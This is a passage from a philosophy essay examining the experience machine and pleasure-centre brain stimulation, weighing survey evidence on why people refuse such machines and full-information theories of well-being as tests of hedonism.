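But disbelief cannot account for most of the refusals. Excluding all the refusals in both of Weijers's groups (44 per cent of 66, or about 29) leaves 37 refusals and 13 acceptances, so 74 per cent of the remaining students still refuse. This calculation takes people's stated reasons at face value, which is risky because someone who can't say why she recoils from the machine may make up a reason.

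Some of the others who refused may have been thinking of their duties. Students wrote that they had responsibilities to other people, although Nozick had said that other people could plug in too. Weijers thinks this is partly Nozick's fault. Readers who are told that their families can plug in too may start to worry about pushing them into it. It would have been better to tell readers to ignore their obligations.

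Guido Löhr found in 2018 that philosophers were no better than laypeople at sticking to the thought experiment's stipulations. Among those who chose reality, 46 per cent of the philosophers and 39 per cent of the laypeople gave reasons that broke the stipulations or added to them. One philosopher wrote that he or she could not ignore a husband and son. The philosophers' answers to different versions of the case were only slightly more consistent than the laypeople's. So the PhilPapers figure probably deserves no more weight than the students' 84 per cent, and perhaps less, since many philosophers first read about the machine in a textbook that presented one answer as correct.

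### Starting on the machine

The best-known alternative explanation is status quo bias, the tendency to prefer the current state of affairs because it is the current one. In one experiment, researchers randomly gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar for filling in a survey, and only about a tenth swapped when given the chance. In another, customers of an electricity company chose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60 per cent of those with an expensive, reliable supply preferred to keep it, as did about the same share of those with a cheap, unreliable one. Only 6 per cent of each group preferred the other group's supply.

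If the same bias makes people refuse Nozick's offer, they should also refuse to leave a machine they are already on. Adam Kolber proposed this reversal in 1994, and Felipe De Brigard tested it in a study published in 2010. In the study's scenario, a visitor tells you that a computer program has produced your whole life so far. McConnell Center's *a response to experience machine* (2022) quotes a wording in which he apologises because the company meant to connect someone else. You can return to your real life, or stay connected and forget the visit.

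De Brigard told different students different things about life outside the machine. The first three results below come from The Chronicle of Higher Education, and the last is based on Weijers's notes, which give a figure of 59 per cent for staying connected.

| What the student learned about real life | Chose reality |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| You are in a maximum-security prison | 13% |
| You are a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |
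| It is not at all like your life so far | 41% |

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives only the 13 per cent, and presents it as the result of reversing Nozick's question. That is misleading, because the figure is three students out of 24, and all 24 were asked to imagine that their real life was in prison. Someone could care a great deal about reality and still not want to spend the rest of her life in a cell.

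The version that gives no information about life outside the machine is a fairer comparison. In Weijers's survey, 84 per cent stayed in reality. If only the status quo mattered, the same share should have stayed on the machine when told they were already on it, but 46 per cent did.

A simple model gives a rough idea of how strong the bias might be. Suppose some people choose reality wherever they start, some choose the machine wherever they start, and the rest stay where they are. Then 54 per cent always choose reality. Together with those who stay put, they make up 84 per cent, so 30 per cent stay put and the remaining 16 per cent always choose the machine. If we use the last row of the table instead of the first, 41 per cent always choose reality and 43 per cent stay put. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, guessed about 25 per cent for status quo bias and put a question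 mark on either side of the figure.

These figures are shaky. De Brigard never put Nozick's question to his students, so the 84% and the 54% come from different groups. With only 24 students in a group, the true figure behind the 54% could easily be anywhere from about 35% to 72%. The two choices also differ in more than their starting point. Nozick offers far better experiences than people have now, while De Brigard's visitor offers a life that might turn out to be much worse. A student who stays connected may just be avoiding that risk, which is not obviously irrational.

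De Brigard's best evidence comes from the students who were told that they were millionaires in Monaco outside the machine. Half of them chose to stay in the machine, turning down a life that was both real and apparently excellent. They might have expected to be lonely in Monaco despite their wealth, but it is hard to believe that they all cared very much about reality as such.

### The stranger who has tried both

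Reversing the scenario shifts the status quo bias to the other side without removing it, so Weijers looked for a case with no status quo. In his scenario, a stranger called Boris learns that he has spent half his life in reality and half on a machine, without ever noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened on the machine. He has to choose one or the other for the rest of his life. Participants said which would be best for him, ignoring the effects on anyone else, and 55 per cent chose the machine.

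The change from 16 per cent to 55 looks like a triumph for the theory of status quo bias, but Weijers had changed several things at once. In his 2018 slides he divides a total difference of 40 points between them. Rewriting Nozick's story to leave out distractions accounts for 16 points, choosing for a stranger instead of oneself for 12, and splitting the stranger's life between the machine and reality for another 12. Only the last of these changes removes the status quo from the story. (Choosing for a stranger might weaken the bias too. It might also make people think less about everything in a life apart from how pleasant it is.)

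In an earlier run, in 2011, 75 of 124 students (60 per cent) chose the machine for a stranger with a divided life, compared with 45 of 93 (48 per cent) for an ordinary stranger. The difference just missed the usual standard for statistical significance, even on a test that assumed its direction in advance.

Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, raises a more basic objection. Someone might think reality is good for Boris in itself and still advise him to plug in, because the machine would give him so much extra pleasure that it outweighs the loss of reality. Rowland calls this view "Pleasure-Weighted Non-Hedonism" and thinks De Brigard's own results suggest many people hold it. De Brigard's students nearly all preferred the machine to prison but divided evenly between the machine and Monaco, as we would expect of people who care about pleasure a lot and reality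 somewhat.

This seems right, and it limits what hedonists can conclude from the Boris case. The 55 per cent agree with hedonism about what he should do, but they may not agree that pleasure is all that matters. The other 45 per cent are also a problem for hedonists, because they thought it best for Boris, for his own sake, to choose a much less enjoyable life, and they had no status quo to favour.

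### When both lives are equally happy

Rowland rewrote the story so that Boris had had half of his best experiences in reality and half on the machine, and would be exactly as happy in either. Rowland recruited 81 people through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and 73 of them (90 per cent) said Boris should choose reality. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had either ticked the wrong box or believed the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

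Participants had to choose one life or the other, so a hedonist who thought the two equally good could not select that answer. Rowland replies that people who saw no difference should have split about evenly between the two options, but the answers were clearly uneven. He also asked everyone to explain their answer, and only one of the 73 said the choice made no difference.

The first reply faces the freebie problem, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises against Rowland's survey. If people can choose reality without giving anything up, even those who are almost certain that it is worthless will all choose it, rather than divide evenly. The written explanations are better evidence, because most participants said that reality matters in itself. Some may have been looking for a reason to give for a choice they had to make. Even so, this is about the best evidence there is for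 the first step of the argument, which infers a real concern for reality from people's answers. It shows very little about how much they care, since nobody had to give up anything.

Rowland's survey also bears more directly on Lin's argument from identical lives than the surveys about plugging in do.

### Friends and family

Basil Smith noticed another difference between Nozick's case and De Brigard's. Anyone who leaves De Brigard's machine loses everybody she knows. Wanting to keep one's friends looks like a good reason to stay rather than a bias.

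Weijers tested this in surveys he described in 2018. He told 140 Americans about a permanent place on a machine where they would meet enhanced versions of their favourite people, though none of the people would be real. Asked what would be best for themselves, 42 per cent said they should accept. He told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own and would be out of reach whatever they decided. In that group, 68 per cent said they should accept.

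Weijers concluded that reality is not very good without family. Refusals fell from 58 per cent to 32 per cent, so nearly half of the original refusals seem to depend on particular people rather than on a general attachment to the real world. This is some evidence against Nozick's view that people want contact with reality as such.

The result is also awkward for hedonists. The machine offered both groups the same experiences, including the company of friends who would seem better than the real ones. If only experience matters, a participant has no selfish reason to care whether her actual friends are outside. People who would stay out for their friends, but enter once their friends had gone, seem to want the friends themselves. Some of them may have been thinking about what they owed their friends, although Weijers told them not to. If they weren't, the result supports Crisp's suggestion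 that what the machine lacks is friendship more than reality.

In his paper on intuitive biases, Weijers dealt with this kind of preference too quickly. He described a Trip to Reality, in which a philosopher at a conference discovers that her life has been a simulation. She takes a pill and looks around the real world, which is a little duller than the simulated one. Nearly all her friends and family are either on machines themselves or do not exist in reality. In Weijers's experience, far more people want to go back to this machine than want to enter Nozick's. He thought the best explanation of both reactions was an irrational attachment to what we have and know.

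Weijers considers the attachment irrational because, in Nozick's case, the simulated family would feel just the same or better, and the user would never know the difference. That reason should convince only someone who already believes that a difference nobody notices can't matter. A defense of hedonism that counts every preference for real people over convincing copies as a bias is therefore circular.

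Weijers's argument from the reversed case is stronger. Someone who wants to return to a simulated husband, knowing he is simulated, apparently doesn't think that unreality ruins a marriage. Weijers calls this a rational preference for familiar relationships and says it supports hedonism. It supports hedonism a little, though a desire theorist could explain the preference just as easily.

Weijers also compared the people who would plug in with those who would not. People who were interested in virtual reality were more likely to accept the machine, as were people who had felt depressed in the past week. He warned that he had tested many variables without correcting for the number of tests, so some of these patterns may be due to chance.

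### Where the preference comes from

Other hedonists accept that people prefer reality and try to explain the preference away. Matthew Silverstein argued in 2000 that the desire for pleasure shapes all our other desires. On this view, we came to want truth, friends and achievements because having them was usually pleasant. We go on wanting them even when we imagine a machine that would give us pleasure without them, so even a refusal to plug in originates in pleasure.

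The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that Silverstein's argument depends on psychological hedonism, the theory that people are motivated only by pleasure, and that the refusals are evidence against this theory. To defend it, he has to suppose that people who knowingly choose the less pleasant life are moved by an unconscious desire for pleasure.

Silverstein can retreat to a claim about how desires develop, which is easier to believe, but it is less clear what that claim proves. A woman may have learned to love music because her mother praised her for practising, but it doesn't follow that praise is the only good thing about her music now. We would need a further reason to think that a desire which grew out of pleasure is mistaken whenever it leads us away from pleasure, and the obvious reason to give is hedonism, the view the argument is meant to defend.

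A more modest version, which surveys could test, is that some people may refuse the machine to avoid the distress of deciding to plug in. Nozick told readers to ignore this distress, but people put off the dentist to avoid a few minutes' discomfort, and the thought of climbing into a tank for ever is worse. Nobody seems to know how many people refuse for this reason.

Sharon Hewitt argued more generally in 2009 that we should not treat our judgements about thought experiments as direct evidence of what is good in itself. She reasoned that we make these judgements before reflecting, without seeing where they come from, and that thinking harder does not always reveal their source.

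That warning is sensible, but it applies to hedonists too. Their best examples also depend on quick reactions, such as the feeling that knowledge and friendship don't benefit someone who takes no joy in them. If we can't trust our reactions to the machine because their origins are hidden, we can't simply trust that feeling either.

### Whether a questionnaire can settle it

Smith thought the surveys were badly designed for their purpose. De Brigard's groups were small, he said little about how he ran the experiments, and his participants were all students. More fundamentally, a student ticking a box in a lecture is not in the same state of mind as someone who actually has to choose.

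Weijers answers the point about students with Smith's results. Smith surveyed a more varied group of people in two countries, using a reversed machine much like De Brigard's. In his survey 71 per cent chose to stay connected, against 59 per cent of De Brigard's students. Weijers attributes most of the gap to Smith's greater emphasis on having to start life again. According to the encyclopedia, the surveys did not have to represent humanity, because their purpose was to test philosophers' claim about everybody's intuitions. Its other argument is that people who aren't facing the choice may judge it more calmly.

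These replies are a problem for anyone who says that everybody answers as Nozick expected, since one group of exceptions is enough. They are not enough to support a positive claim about what people value, which De Brigard seems to make in the title of a recent chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard 2025). In it he again appeals to status quo bias and risk aversion, and points to people who find meaning and fulfilment in Second Life, an online virtual world. But more than half of the students in his plainest scenario chose to leave for a reality they knew nothing about. And users of Second Life meet one another there, so they aren't much like a person alone in a tank.

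People filling in a form may be calm, but the number who disregarded the instructions suggests that some of them weren't thinking carefully.

### How much the refusals count for

Refusals of the experience machine are evidence that people care about reality, or that reality is good for them, because we would expect refusals more if either were true than if neither were. The encyclopedia says that good evidence for a hypothesis must be consistent with that hypothesis alone, but hardly any evidence for anything meets that standard.

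Suppose, using invented figures, that someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that reality is good for us in itself. She thinks widespread refusal would be 90 per cent likely if it is, and 60 per cent likely if it is not, since fear, duty and habit might produce it anyway. When she learns that most people refuse, her confidence should rise from 50 per cent to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6), which is 60 per cent. If she thought widespread refusal equally likely either way, her confidence should not change. Before De Brigard, many philosophers wrote as if the chance of widespread refusal would be close to zero if reality were not good for us in itself. The surveys are a good reason to raise that estimate, but they don't show that refusal is equally likely either way.

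People's refusals to enter the experience machine are weak evidence against hedonism, but the surveys are not evidence for it. The surveys seem to show that many people care about something besides their own experience, that particular friends and relations are a large part of it, and that a big enough gain in pleasure will often outweigh it. Surveys cannot establish whether people are right to care about these things.

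### Pills and pure pleasure

Nearly all this evidence is about machines that replace the world with a false one, which the surgeon's electrode does not do.

A study by Hindriks and Douven comes closer to the electrode by offering some participants a pill instead of a machine. Acceptance rose from 29 to 53 per cent. The pill makes its user feel very much better but doesn't change her perception of the world. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it therefore tests something different from the machine, namely whether people would give up feelings that suit their situation for the sake of pleasure. That makes it the more useful test for the electrode. But swallowing a pill is ordinary, and someone who takes one can presumably still go to work and see her friends. The 53 per cent might not agree to an operation that would leave them lying in bed.

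Inglis (2021) described a future in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that produces a constant high like that of heroin, with no virtual world. She asked participants at a Chinese university whether this was a good future that we should desire to achieve, and only 5.3 per cent said yes. She concluded that pure pleasure machines refute hedonism even if Nozick's machine does not.

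Her question, though, is about the future of the world, not about how good a life is for the person living it. People might reject such a future because nobody agreed to it, or because it would end everything they admire, and still think that each of its inhabitants was very well off. According to the encyclopedia, connecting everybody probably brings in moral judgements, contrary to Inglis's intention. Some participants may also have pictured the machine as boring or disgusting, although someone on a constant high could hardly be bored.

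People were ten times as likely to accept the pill as to approve of Inglis's future. Deception can't explain the difference, because neither scenario involves any. The participants, the questions, the scale and the amount of ordinary life that would be left were all different. To find out what people think of the surgeon's offer, researchers would have to describe a single patient, say whether she keeps working and seeing her friends, and ask how good her life is for her.

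## What full understanding of happiness would change

Almost nobody who answered these surveys had felt anything like the pleasure they were asked about, and few had ever needed to work out what happiness is. A hedonist might set their answers aside and ask what a person would choose if she fully understood happiness. According to premise (3) of the argument for stimulation, an agent who fully understands what ultimate happiness is, and who seeks her own, will choose whatever gives her the most of it.

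### What there is to understand

The woman considering the surgeon's offer could fail to understand happiness in several ways. She might believe the wrong theory, such as that only pleasure is good for her, when friendship is too. She might have the right theory but not know what the electrode would do to the rest of her life. Or she might know all this and still not know how the current would feel. The philosopher Frank Jackson made this last kind of ignorance famous with the story of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has never seen any. Many people think that Mary learns what seeing red is like when she first sees something red.

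If full understanding includes knowing the true theory, the woman will know whether the electrode is best for her, but only because we have stipulated that she knows, which doesn't help us find out. Some philosophers have therefore tried to describe a well-informed person without assuming she knows anything about value, and then asked what she would want. Some of them also think that her wanting something makes it good for her.

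### Mill's judges

*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) traces this approach partly to Mill. Mill said that the better of two pleasures is the one that all or almost all people who have experienced both prefer, leaving aside any feeling that they ought to prefer it. In his view, if a pig disagrees with Socrates about which of their lives is better, it does so because it knows only its own.

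Mill meant this to favour poetry over push-pin, but it also counts against people who refuse the electrode, since they too have experienced only one of the two options. Pearce similarly thinks that wireheading sounds dull to people who haven't tried it but is always enthralling to those who have, as he writes in HedWeb's *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014), a collection of his contributions to an online forum.

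Very few people have tried pleasurable brain stimulation. The man with electrodes in his nucleus accumbens had tried several settings and asked for slightly more current. Portenoy's patient begged her family to take her stimulator away and then to give it back. Neither had felt anything like what the surgeon promises.

Suppose a thousand people tried the surgeon's electrode for a month and 950 chose to keep it. Mill would not have had to accept their verdict. He knew that people who have enjoyed the higher pleasures sometimes give them up for lower ones, but he thought they did so only after losing the capacity for the higher ones. He compared this capacity to a tender plant that dies easily if neglected. So he would have asked whether the 950 could still enjoy higher pleasures, such as poetry.

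We would need a separate test of whether people who choose the electrode have lost the capacity for other pleasures, such as whether they still follow and enjoy *King Lear* when the current is off. If the choice itself disqualified them as judges, no possible result could favour the electrode.

The timing of the judges' verdict also matters. Pearce points out that with an electrode in the right place, a person would find everything funny, even her own child drowning in front of her. He thinks her amusement would misrepresent what was happening. A judge who gives her verdict while her brain is being stimulated may be in a similar position, since she might be delighted with any life described to her.

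Someone who waits until the current is off to compare stimulation with ordinary life may find ordinary life flat. In Sobel's example, a careful person trying to find her favourite ice cream flavour would clean her palate between flavours, be equally hungry for each, and vary the order, because a trace of toothpaste can spoil the first spoonful. The electrode might dull other pleasures for months, and by the time that effect wore off, its user might no longer remember clearly how good the current had felt.

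### Brandt, Railton and the informed self

On a full-information account, what is good for a person is what she would want for herself if fully informed. This improves on the simplest desire theory, because people often want things through ignorance. Sobel describes a woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible. He also imagines someone who would love pineapple but has never tasted it and has no wish to.

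In 1979, the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed testing desires by what he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments, and sees which of her desires survive. *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman 1988) retells the example of a Harvard professor who is considering a job in Los Angeles. Brandt advises him to ask whether he would prefer the new job after cognitive psychotherapy.

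The woman could test her reluctance in the same way. Repeatedly picturing a successful operation might remove any squeamishness about wires in her head but leave her wish to see her friends. She would also have to test her desire for the electrode, perhaps by picturing the twenty years she would spend in bed.

It is unclear how much picturing is enough. Brandt counted a desire as irrational only to the extent that repeated picturing would actually weaken it. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* objects that "would" already refers to imaginary conditions, so adding "actually" does not limit how much repetition we may imagine. If enough repetition could eliminate nearly any desire, surviving the test would mainly show how resistant a desire was to change.

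Peter Railton gave the informed person a different job. In his version, quoted in Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires*, we do not ask what the informed self wants for herself. We ask what she would want her actual self to want, when she considers her actual self's situation. In outline:

*X is good for me if and only if my fully informed self, contemplating my situation, would want me to want X.*

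Shemmer explains the reason for this change using the example of a labourer who has had little schooling. The labourer's informed self has learned mathematics and loves proving difficult theorems, but it doesn't follow that the labourer himself would gain anything by trying to prove one.

Railton's version has an advantage over simpler accounts in the case of stimulation. An informed self who has felt the stimulation may have come to crave it, and a simpler account would count that craving in its favour. On Railton's account, she could crave it and still advise her actual self never to start, as a smoker might advise his younger brother. Portenoy's patient did something similar when she handed over her stimulator.

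The philosopher David Enoch doubts that anyone who thinks desires make things good has a reason to prefer informed desires to actual ones. We make sure a watch has a working battery because there is a correct time for it to show. If the time were whatever the watch showed, we would have no reason to change the battery. Similarly, if desires make things good, we seem to have no reason to correct them. If we correct them so that they track what is good, something other than desire must already have made it good.

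Sobel replies that information gives people a more accurate idea of what they are choosing. Someone who has never tasted pineapple has no real opinion about it, and tasting it lets her form one, whether or not there was already a fact about its value. This seems a good reply, and it also explains why the woman's current reluctance is poor evidence about the electrode, since she doesn't know what she is refusing.

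### Whether one mind could know both lives

Railton's informed self has to know what every life open to her would be like, and several philosophers have argued that nobody could know this.

Velleman objects that any fact must be presented in some form, and different forms may move the same person differently. The surgeon could show the woman a close-up of a patient's blissful face or a film, taken from across the room, of the same patient lying alone for a whole afternoon. Both would be accurate. Brandt asks for the most vivid presentation, but that does not settle which one she should see.

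In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel asks how one person could compare many lives. A report about each life might not be enough, for the same reason that Mary's textbooks were not, so the informed self may have to live them all. The essayist Gwern, outlining the argument in *Against utilitarianism*, distinguishes two ways she could do this.

If she lived the lives one after another and remembered each of them, she would not experience the later lives as the people in them do. After twenty years of bliss, for example, she would spend a schoolteacher's quiet Sunday comparing it with the bliss, while the schoolteacher would just enjoy the afternoon. She might also reach a different verdict if she lived the two lives in the opposite order.

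To avoid this, she could forget each life before starting the next and recover all her memories at the end. She would then remember both the bliss and the Sunday as they were. But each life had its own standards, and what seemed wonderful by one may have seemed pointless by another. Somebody has to decide between them at the end, and the procedure doesn't specify whose standards to use. Sobel also suggests, in a passage quoted by Murphy (1999), that the limits we are imagining away help shape our capacity to value anything. After a thousand lifetimes, a person might not care about anything that now matters to her.

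The philosopher Connie Rosati (1995) has a similar objection, which Shemmer thinks succeeds. To be fully informed about an event, someone would have to experience it from every point of view she might have had. But some points of view exclude others. For example, nobody can hear a piece of music both knowing and not knowing how it ends.

*Against utilitarianism* collects several replies. Gerald Beaulieu argues that a good enough memory would let one person appreciate different viewpoints. Anton Tupa doubts that the judge has to live a life to assess it, since knowing what something is like is not a judgement of its value. Stephen Campbell suggests comparing lives in pairs and accepting rough results, as we do with ice cream. We can also accept that some lives are neither clearly better nor clearly worse than others, just as some men are borderline cases of baldness. Murphy suggests that an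 account that required less information might escape these objections.

The last suggestion helps the woman most, because she has only two lives to compare and the objections are stronger against a complete ranking of possible lives than against a single choice. But the electrode is a particularly bad case for comparison. Most experiences change people only a little, while this one might change her so much that the result would depend on which life she lived first.

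### Why trust the informed self

Even if a fully informed self is possible, the woman might ask why its wishes should matter to her. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, says these theories are attractive because they tie a person's good to her own motivations, so it cannot be something she doesn't care about. But the more the informed self differs from her, the weaker this tie becomes. Loeb also objects that acquiring the information would take lifetimes. Gwern replies that this is a practical difficulty for humans, and that nothing in physics rules out a mind that could do it.

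According to Norlin's (1995) review, Rosati accepts that what is good for a person has to connect with what that person cares about. She argues that a person who is told that her informed self wants X for her can reasonably object that the informed self isn't really her, because gaining so much information might have changed her character, perhaps for the worse.

Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers that a person's ideals are already part of what motivates her, so her informed self need not lose sight of the kind of person she hopes to be. Sarch (2010) goes further and rejects Rosati's starting point, that nothing can be good for someone who cannot care about it. He examines five arguments for this claim and finds that none of them works.

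Shemmer imagines an informed self who has undergone a religious conversion that the facts allowed but did not require. The convert now wants his actual self to convert too, but even after hearing the advice, his actual self thinks converting would be unreasonable. Similarly, an informed self who had experienced the electrode might say that nothing else is worth having, but be unable to give a reason that would mean anything to someone who had not felt the stimulation.

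Shemmer points out that solving the problem by requiring the informed self to be benevolent would be circular, because a benevolent adviser is one who wants what is good for the other person, and the account was supposed to explain what is good for a person. He suggests instead that the informed self should give only advice that she could justify, at least in principle, to someone whom the actual self has reason to trust. This would exclude the convert's enthusiasm, but it might also exclude good advice about the electrode, because perhaps the only thing she could say for an extraordinary pleasure is how it feels.

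### Choosing beforehand

The woman has to decide before she knows how the current feels. The philosopher L. A. Paul has argued that many important decisions have this problem, and her best-known example is whether to have a first child. Cath sets out Paul's argument in *Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection*. A person cannot know what a radically new kind of experience is like until she has had it, so she cannot know its subjective value, which is the value of what it is like to have it. She therefore cannot rationally choose by comparing that value with the value of going without.

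Cath thinks that people can know what an experience is like to different degrees, and that Paul's argument may therefore rely on an ambiguity. Someone who has never had a child cannot know exactly what having one is like, but she may know roughly from looking after a nephew and listening to her friends, and that may be enough to judge the experience's value.

The electrode is both an easier and a harder case than Paul's example. It is easier because the surgeon has told the woman how pleasant it will be. If hedonism is true, that is all she needs to know about the feeling, just as someone can learn from a reliable friend that she would prefer pineapple to apples. Paul's argument is therefore more of a problem for people who think experiences can have value apart from being pleasant, because knowing that the current feels like +8 would not tell them whether it feels shallow.

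It is harder because the experience might also change what she cares about. Paul calls an experience transformative in the full sense if it both teaches someone something she could not have learned otherwise and changes what she cares about. The woman then faces the conflict between present and later desires that Forrester found in the desire machine, and she does not know how the later desires would feel.

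Paul suggests that people can choose a transformative experience to discover what it is like and who they will become. This would be a reason to try the electrode for an afternoon, but hardly a reason to have it for life.

A trial sounds sensible, and we can roughly estimate its value to a woman who has no guarantee from her surgeon of how the current will feel. Suppose she thinks it is equally likely to feel like +5 or −3 an hour, and her ordinary life is worth +2. If she has to decide for life, the electrode's expected value is +1, so she should refuse. If she can try it for a week first, she will keep it if it feels like +5 and return to her ordinary life if it feels like −3, so the offer is worth (5 + 2) ÷ 2 = 3.5.

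But stimulation can produce wanting without liking. Let *h* be the chance that a week of it would leave her unable to stop, whether or not she liked it. The trial is then worth 3.5(1 − *h*) + *h*, which falls below +2 when *h* is more than 60 per cent. So she has reason to try it even at a fairly large risk of addiction. But if the bad outcome were −13 instead of −3, being unable to stop would have an expected value of −4, and the trial would stop being worthwhile at a risk of 20 per cent.

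### What is best, what there is reason to do, and what moves us

Even if the woman overcomes these difficulties and concludes that stimulation would be best for her, she could turn it down without being confused. That conclusion is about her well-being, while what she has most reason to choose depends on everything that matters to the decision, including other people. Neither judgement is the same as being moved to choose stimulation, which is a fact about her psychology.

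A woman offered an electrode that would stimulate her brain's pleasure system might have a six-year-old daughter who would miss her terribly. Or she might be close to finding out why a bridge collapsed, and think that someone ought to know even if the answer will make her miserable. In either case, she can say that the electrode would be better for her but that she has more reason to refuse it.

Full-information accounts have to allow for this. If a person's good included everything she would want when fully informed, then a mother who refused the electrode for her daughter's sake would automatically be doing what was best for herself, and nobody could knowingly make a sacrifice. Sobel notes that such accounts have therefore usually counted only some informed desires, but that it has proved difficult to say which. The wish for the daughter's happiness seems easy to exclude, but the wish to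 know about the bridge is not. If knowing would be part of the woman's own good, she is denying that stimulation is best for her. But if she wants the truth regardless of what it does for her, she is accepting that stimulation is best for her and declining it anyway.

Premise (3) avoids these cases because an agent that seeks only its own happiness has most reason to do what is best for itself. But understanding happiness does not turn anyone into this kind of agent. A doctor can understand health perfectly and still damage her own by working nights in an epidemic.

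A self-interested agent can also fail to do what she thinks best. She may fear surgeons or keep putting off the appointment. Portenoy's patient had the opposite problem: she often felt moved to turn up the current when she thought she should leave it alone. We could define a fully rational agent as one that always does what it judges best. Premise (3) would then avoid this objection, but it would apply to very few people.

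### Wanting more than pleasure

Two writers on artificial intelligence, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, have argued that people do not want pleasure alone. Yudkowsky has said he would never take a pill that simulated the joy of scientific discovery, even if it were more fun than doing science, because he wants to make the discovery.

Muehlhauser's case begins with a variation on the experience machine. Neuroscientists attach someone to a device that gives maximal pleasure for the rest of an abnormally long life, and send her into deep space at nearly the speed of light so that nobody can interfere. Most people tell him they would refuse. He concedes that we may be mistaken about our own desires, so he adds evidence from neuroscience. Rats normally dislike very strong doses of salt. In one experiment, researchers gave such doses to rats that were short of salt for the first time in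 their lives. The rats' brains showed signs of wanting the salt at the first encounter, before the rats had ever enjoyed it.

This is good evidence against the theory that all wanting comes from remembered pleasure, and Muehlhauser was arguing partly against people who think pleasure motivates everything we do. But this is much weaker evidence about what is good for us. A smoker may want a cigarette he knows he won't enjoy, but nobody concludes from this that cigarettes are good for him in themselves.

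A defender of stimulation can also reply that people might lose wants like Yudkowsky's on reflection. Curiosity and ambition were useful to our ancestors, who had to master their surroundings. If machines did all the exploring and building that anyone needed, a person who thought hard about this might stop caring whether she made discoveries, and be content to have the enjoyment directly. Some people who dislike wireheading admit that they would accept it if nothing they did could make any difference.

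They might, but the reply is only an untested prediction about what reflection would do. Learning where a desire came from does not always weaken it. Most parents know why evolution made them love their children, and they still love them. Reflection might also weaken the desire for pleasure. Someone who spent every morning for a month picturing twenty years of bliss might be sick of the idea by the end.

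To show that reflection favours pleasure in particular, hedonists need some difference between the value of pleasure and the value of everything else, and Yudkowsky denies that there is one. In a remark that HedWeb quotes, he suggests that happiness seems desirable in itself because the mind mistakes its own motivation for a feature of the thing that motivates it.

### Whether feeling pleasure reveals its value

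Some hedonists think we have better grounds for believing that pleasure is good than for believing that friendship or truth is. Our beliefs about friendship and truth come from our upbringing, culture and evolution, any of which might have misled us. But these hedonists think we can tell directly that pleasure is good when we feel it.

Sinhababu, in *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, develops this into an argument. In outline:

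1. In any moral disagreement, at least one side is mistaken.
2. Moral disagreement is widespread, so moral error must be widespread too.
3. If error about a subject is widespread, we should keep only those beliefs about it that come from a reliable process.
4. The only reliable process that can tell us that something is good is introspection, and what it tells us is that pleasure is good.
5. So we should believe only that pleasure is good and pain bad, and whatever follows from this.

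In support of (2), Sinhababu retells a scene from the end of the *Odyssey*. Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for being insolent and sleeping with his mother's suitors. Homer treats it as a minor incident in a happy ending. Sinhababu thinks that people who could enjoy this story disagreed deeply with us, and that differences in information cannot explain the disagreement.

Claim (4) depends on a comparison with colour. When we look at a lemon and attend to our experience, we can tell that the yellow is bright. Likewise, Sinhababu says, when we attend to a pleasure, we can tell that it is good. He admits that he occasionally doubts whether pleasure is good, but says that eating or drinking something nice convinces him again.

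Sharon Hewitt Rawlette, who questioned the use of thought experiments under the name Sharon Hewitt, defends the related view in *The Feeling of Value* (2016) that goodness is a quality all positive experiences share, and that we get our idea of goodness from feeling it. Rachels makes a more cautious claim in *Hedonic Value* (1998), that severe pain gives the sufferer evidence that it is bad in some way.

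Pearce thinks the same reasoning applies to any sufficiently intelligent being. He and Yudkowsky discussed an imaginary machine that wants only to make paperclips. Yudkowsky thought the machine could grasp what human agony is like without being moved by it. Pearce replied that anyone who is not disturbed by agony has not understood it, because being disturbing is part of what agony is. He thought that if the machine felt bliss, it might give up all its paperclips to make more bliss.

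If these arguments work, someone who fully understood happiness would have a reason to believe that pleasure is valuable, and she would not have that reason to believe that anything else is. But each argument is open to doubt.

One worry is that "pleasure feels good" may just mean that pleasure is pleasant. Someone who doubts that a sadist's pleasure is good doesn't doubt that it feels good to the sadist. In an essay against this family of arguments, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says that if the value of pleasure is something beyond the pleasure itself, then being acquainted with the pleasure does not acquaint us with its value. Sinhababu tries to avoid this by saying that goodness is pleasure, as water is H₂O. But people drank water for thousands of years without discovering that it was H₂O, and he concedes that an identity of this kind does not guarantee that introspection will reveal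 it. He therefore also needs his theory that moral concepts are about what feelings such as hope and delight accurately represent, which many people who feel pleasure will not accept.

People also disagree about pleasure. Some think sexual pleasure is bad, which Sinhababu attributes to disgust and guilt overpowering their introspection. He may be right, but someone who thinks knowledge is valuable could likewise say that we see its value clearly when nothing interferes. Sinhababu has to show that introspection is reliable about value as well as about brightness, which is hard because philosophers disagree over whether it detects any value at all.

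His answer to evolutionary doubts has a similar gap. He argues that creatures needed to know what they were experiencing to survive, so evolution made introspection reliable, and the belief that pleasure is good is a by-product. But creatures that thought well of food and sex would have had more offspring whether or not pleasure was really good, so evolution may have favored the belief more directly than he allows.

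Pearce also tells Yudkowsky that drugs acting on the right sites could produce pure bliss without any desire, which he compares to Buddhist nirvana. This conflicts with his claim about bliss, because a mind in that state could know exactly what bliss is like and not be moved to seek more of it. His claim is more convincing about agony, since it is hard to imagine being in agony and not minding. But the woman is not in agony, so a reason to escape agony gives her no reason to accept the surgeon's offer.

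Sinhababu says that his argument, even if it succeeds completely, leads us to doubt other values, not to deny them. The woman would stop believing that friendship is good in itself without coming to believe that it isn't. If she thought there was some chance that it was, she might still give it some weight, and then a slight gain in pleasure would not be enough for her to give up her friends.

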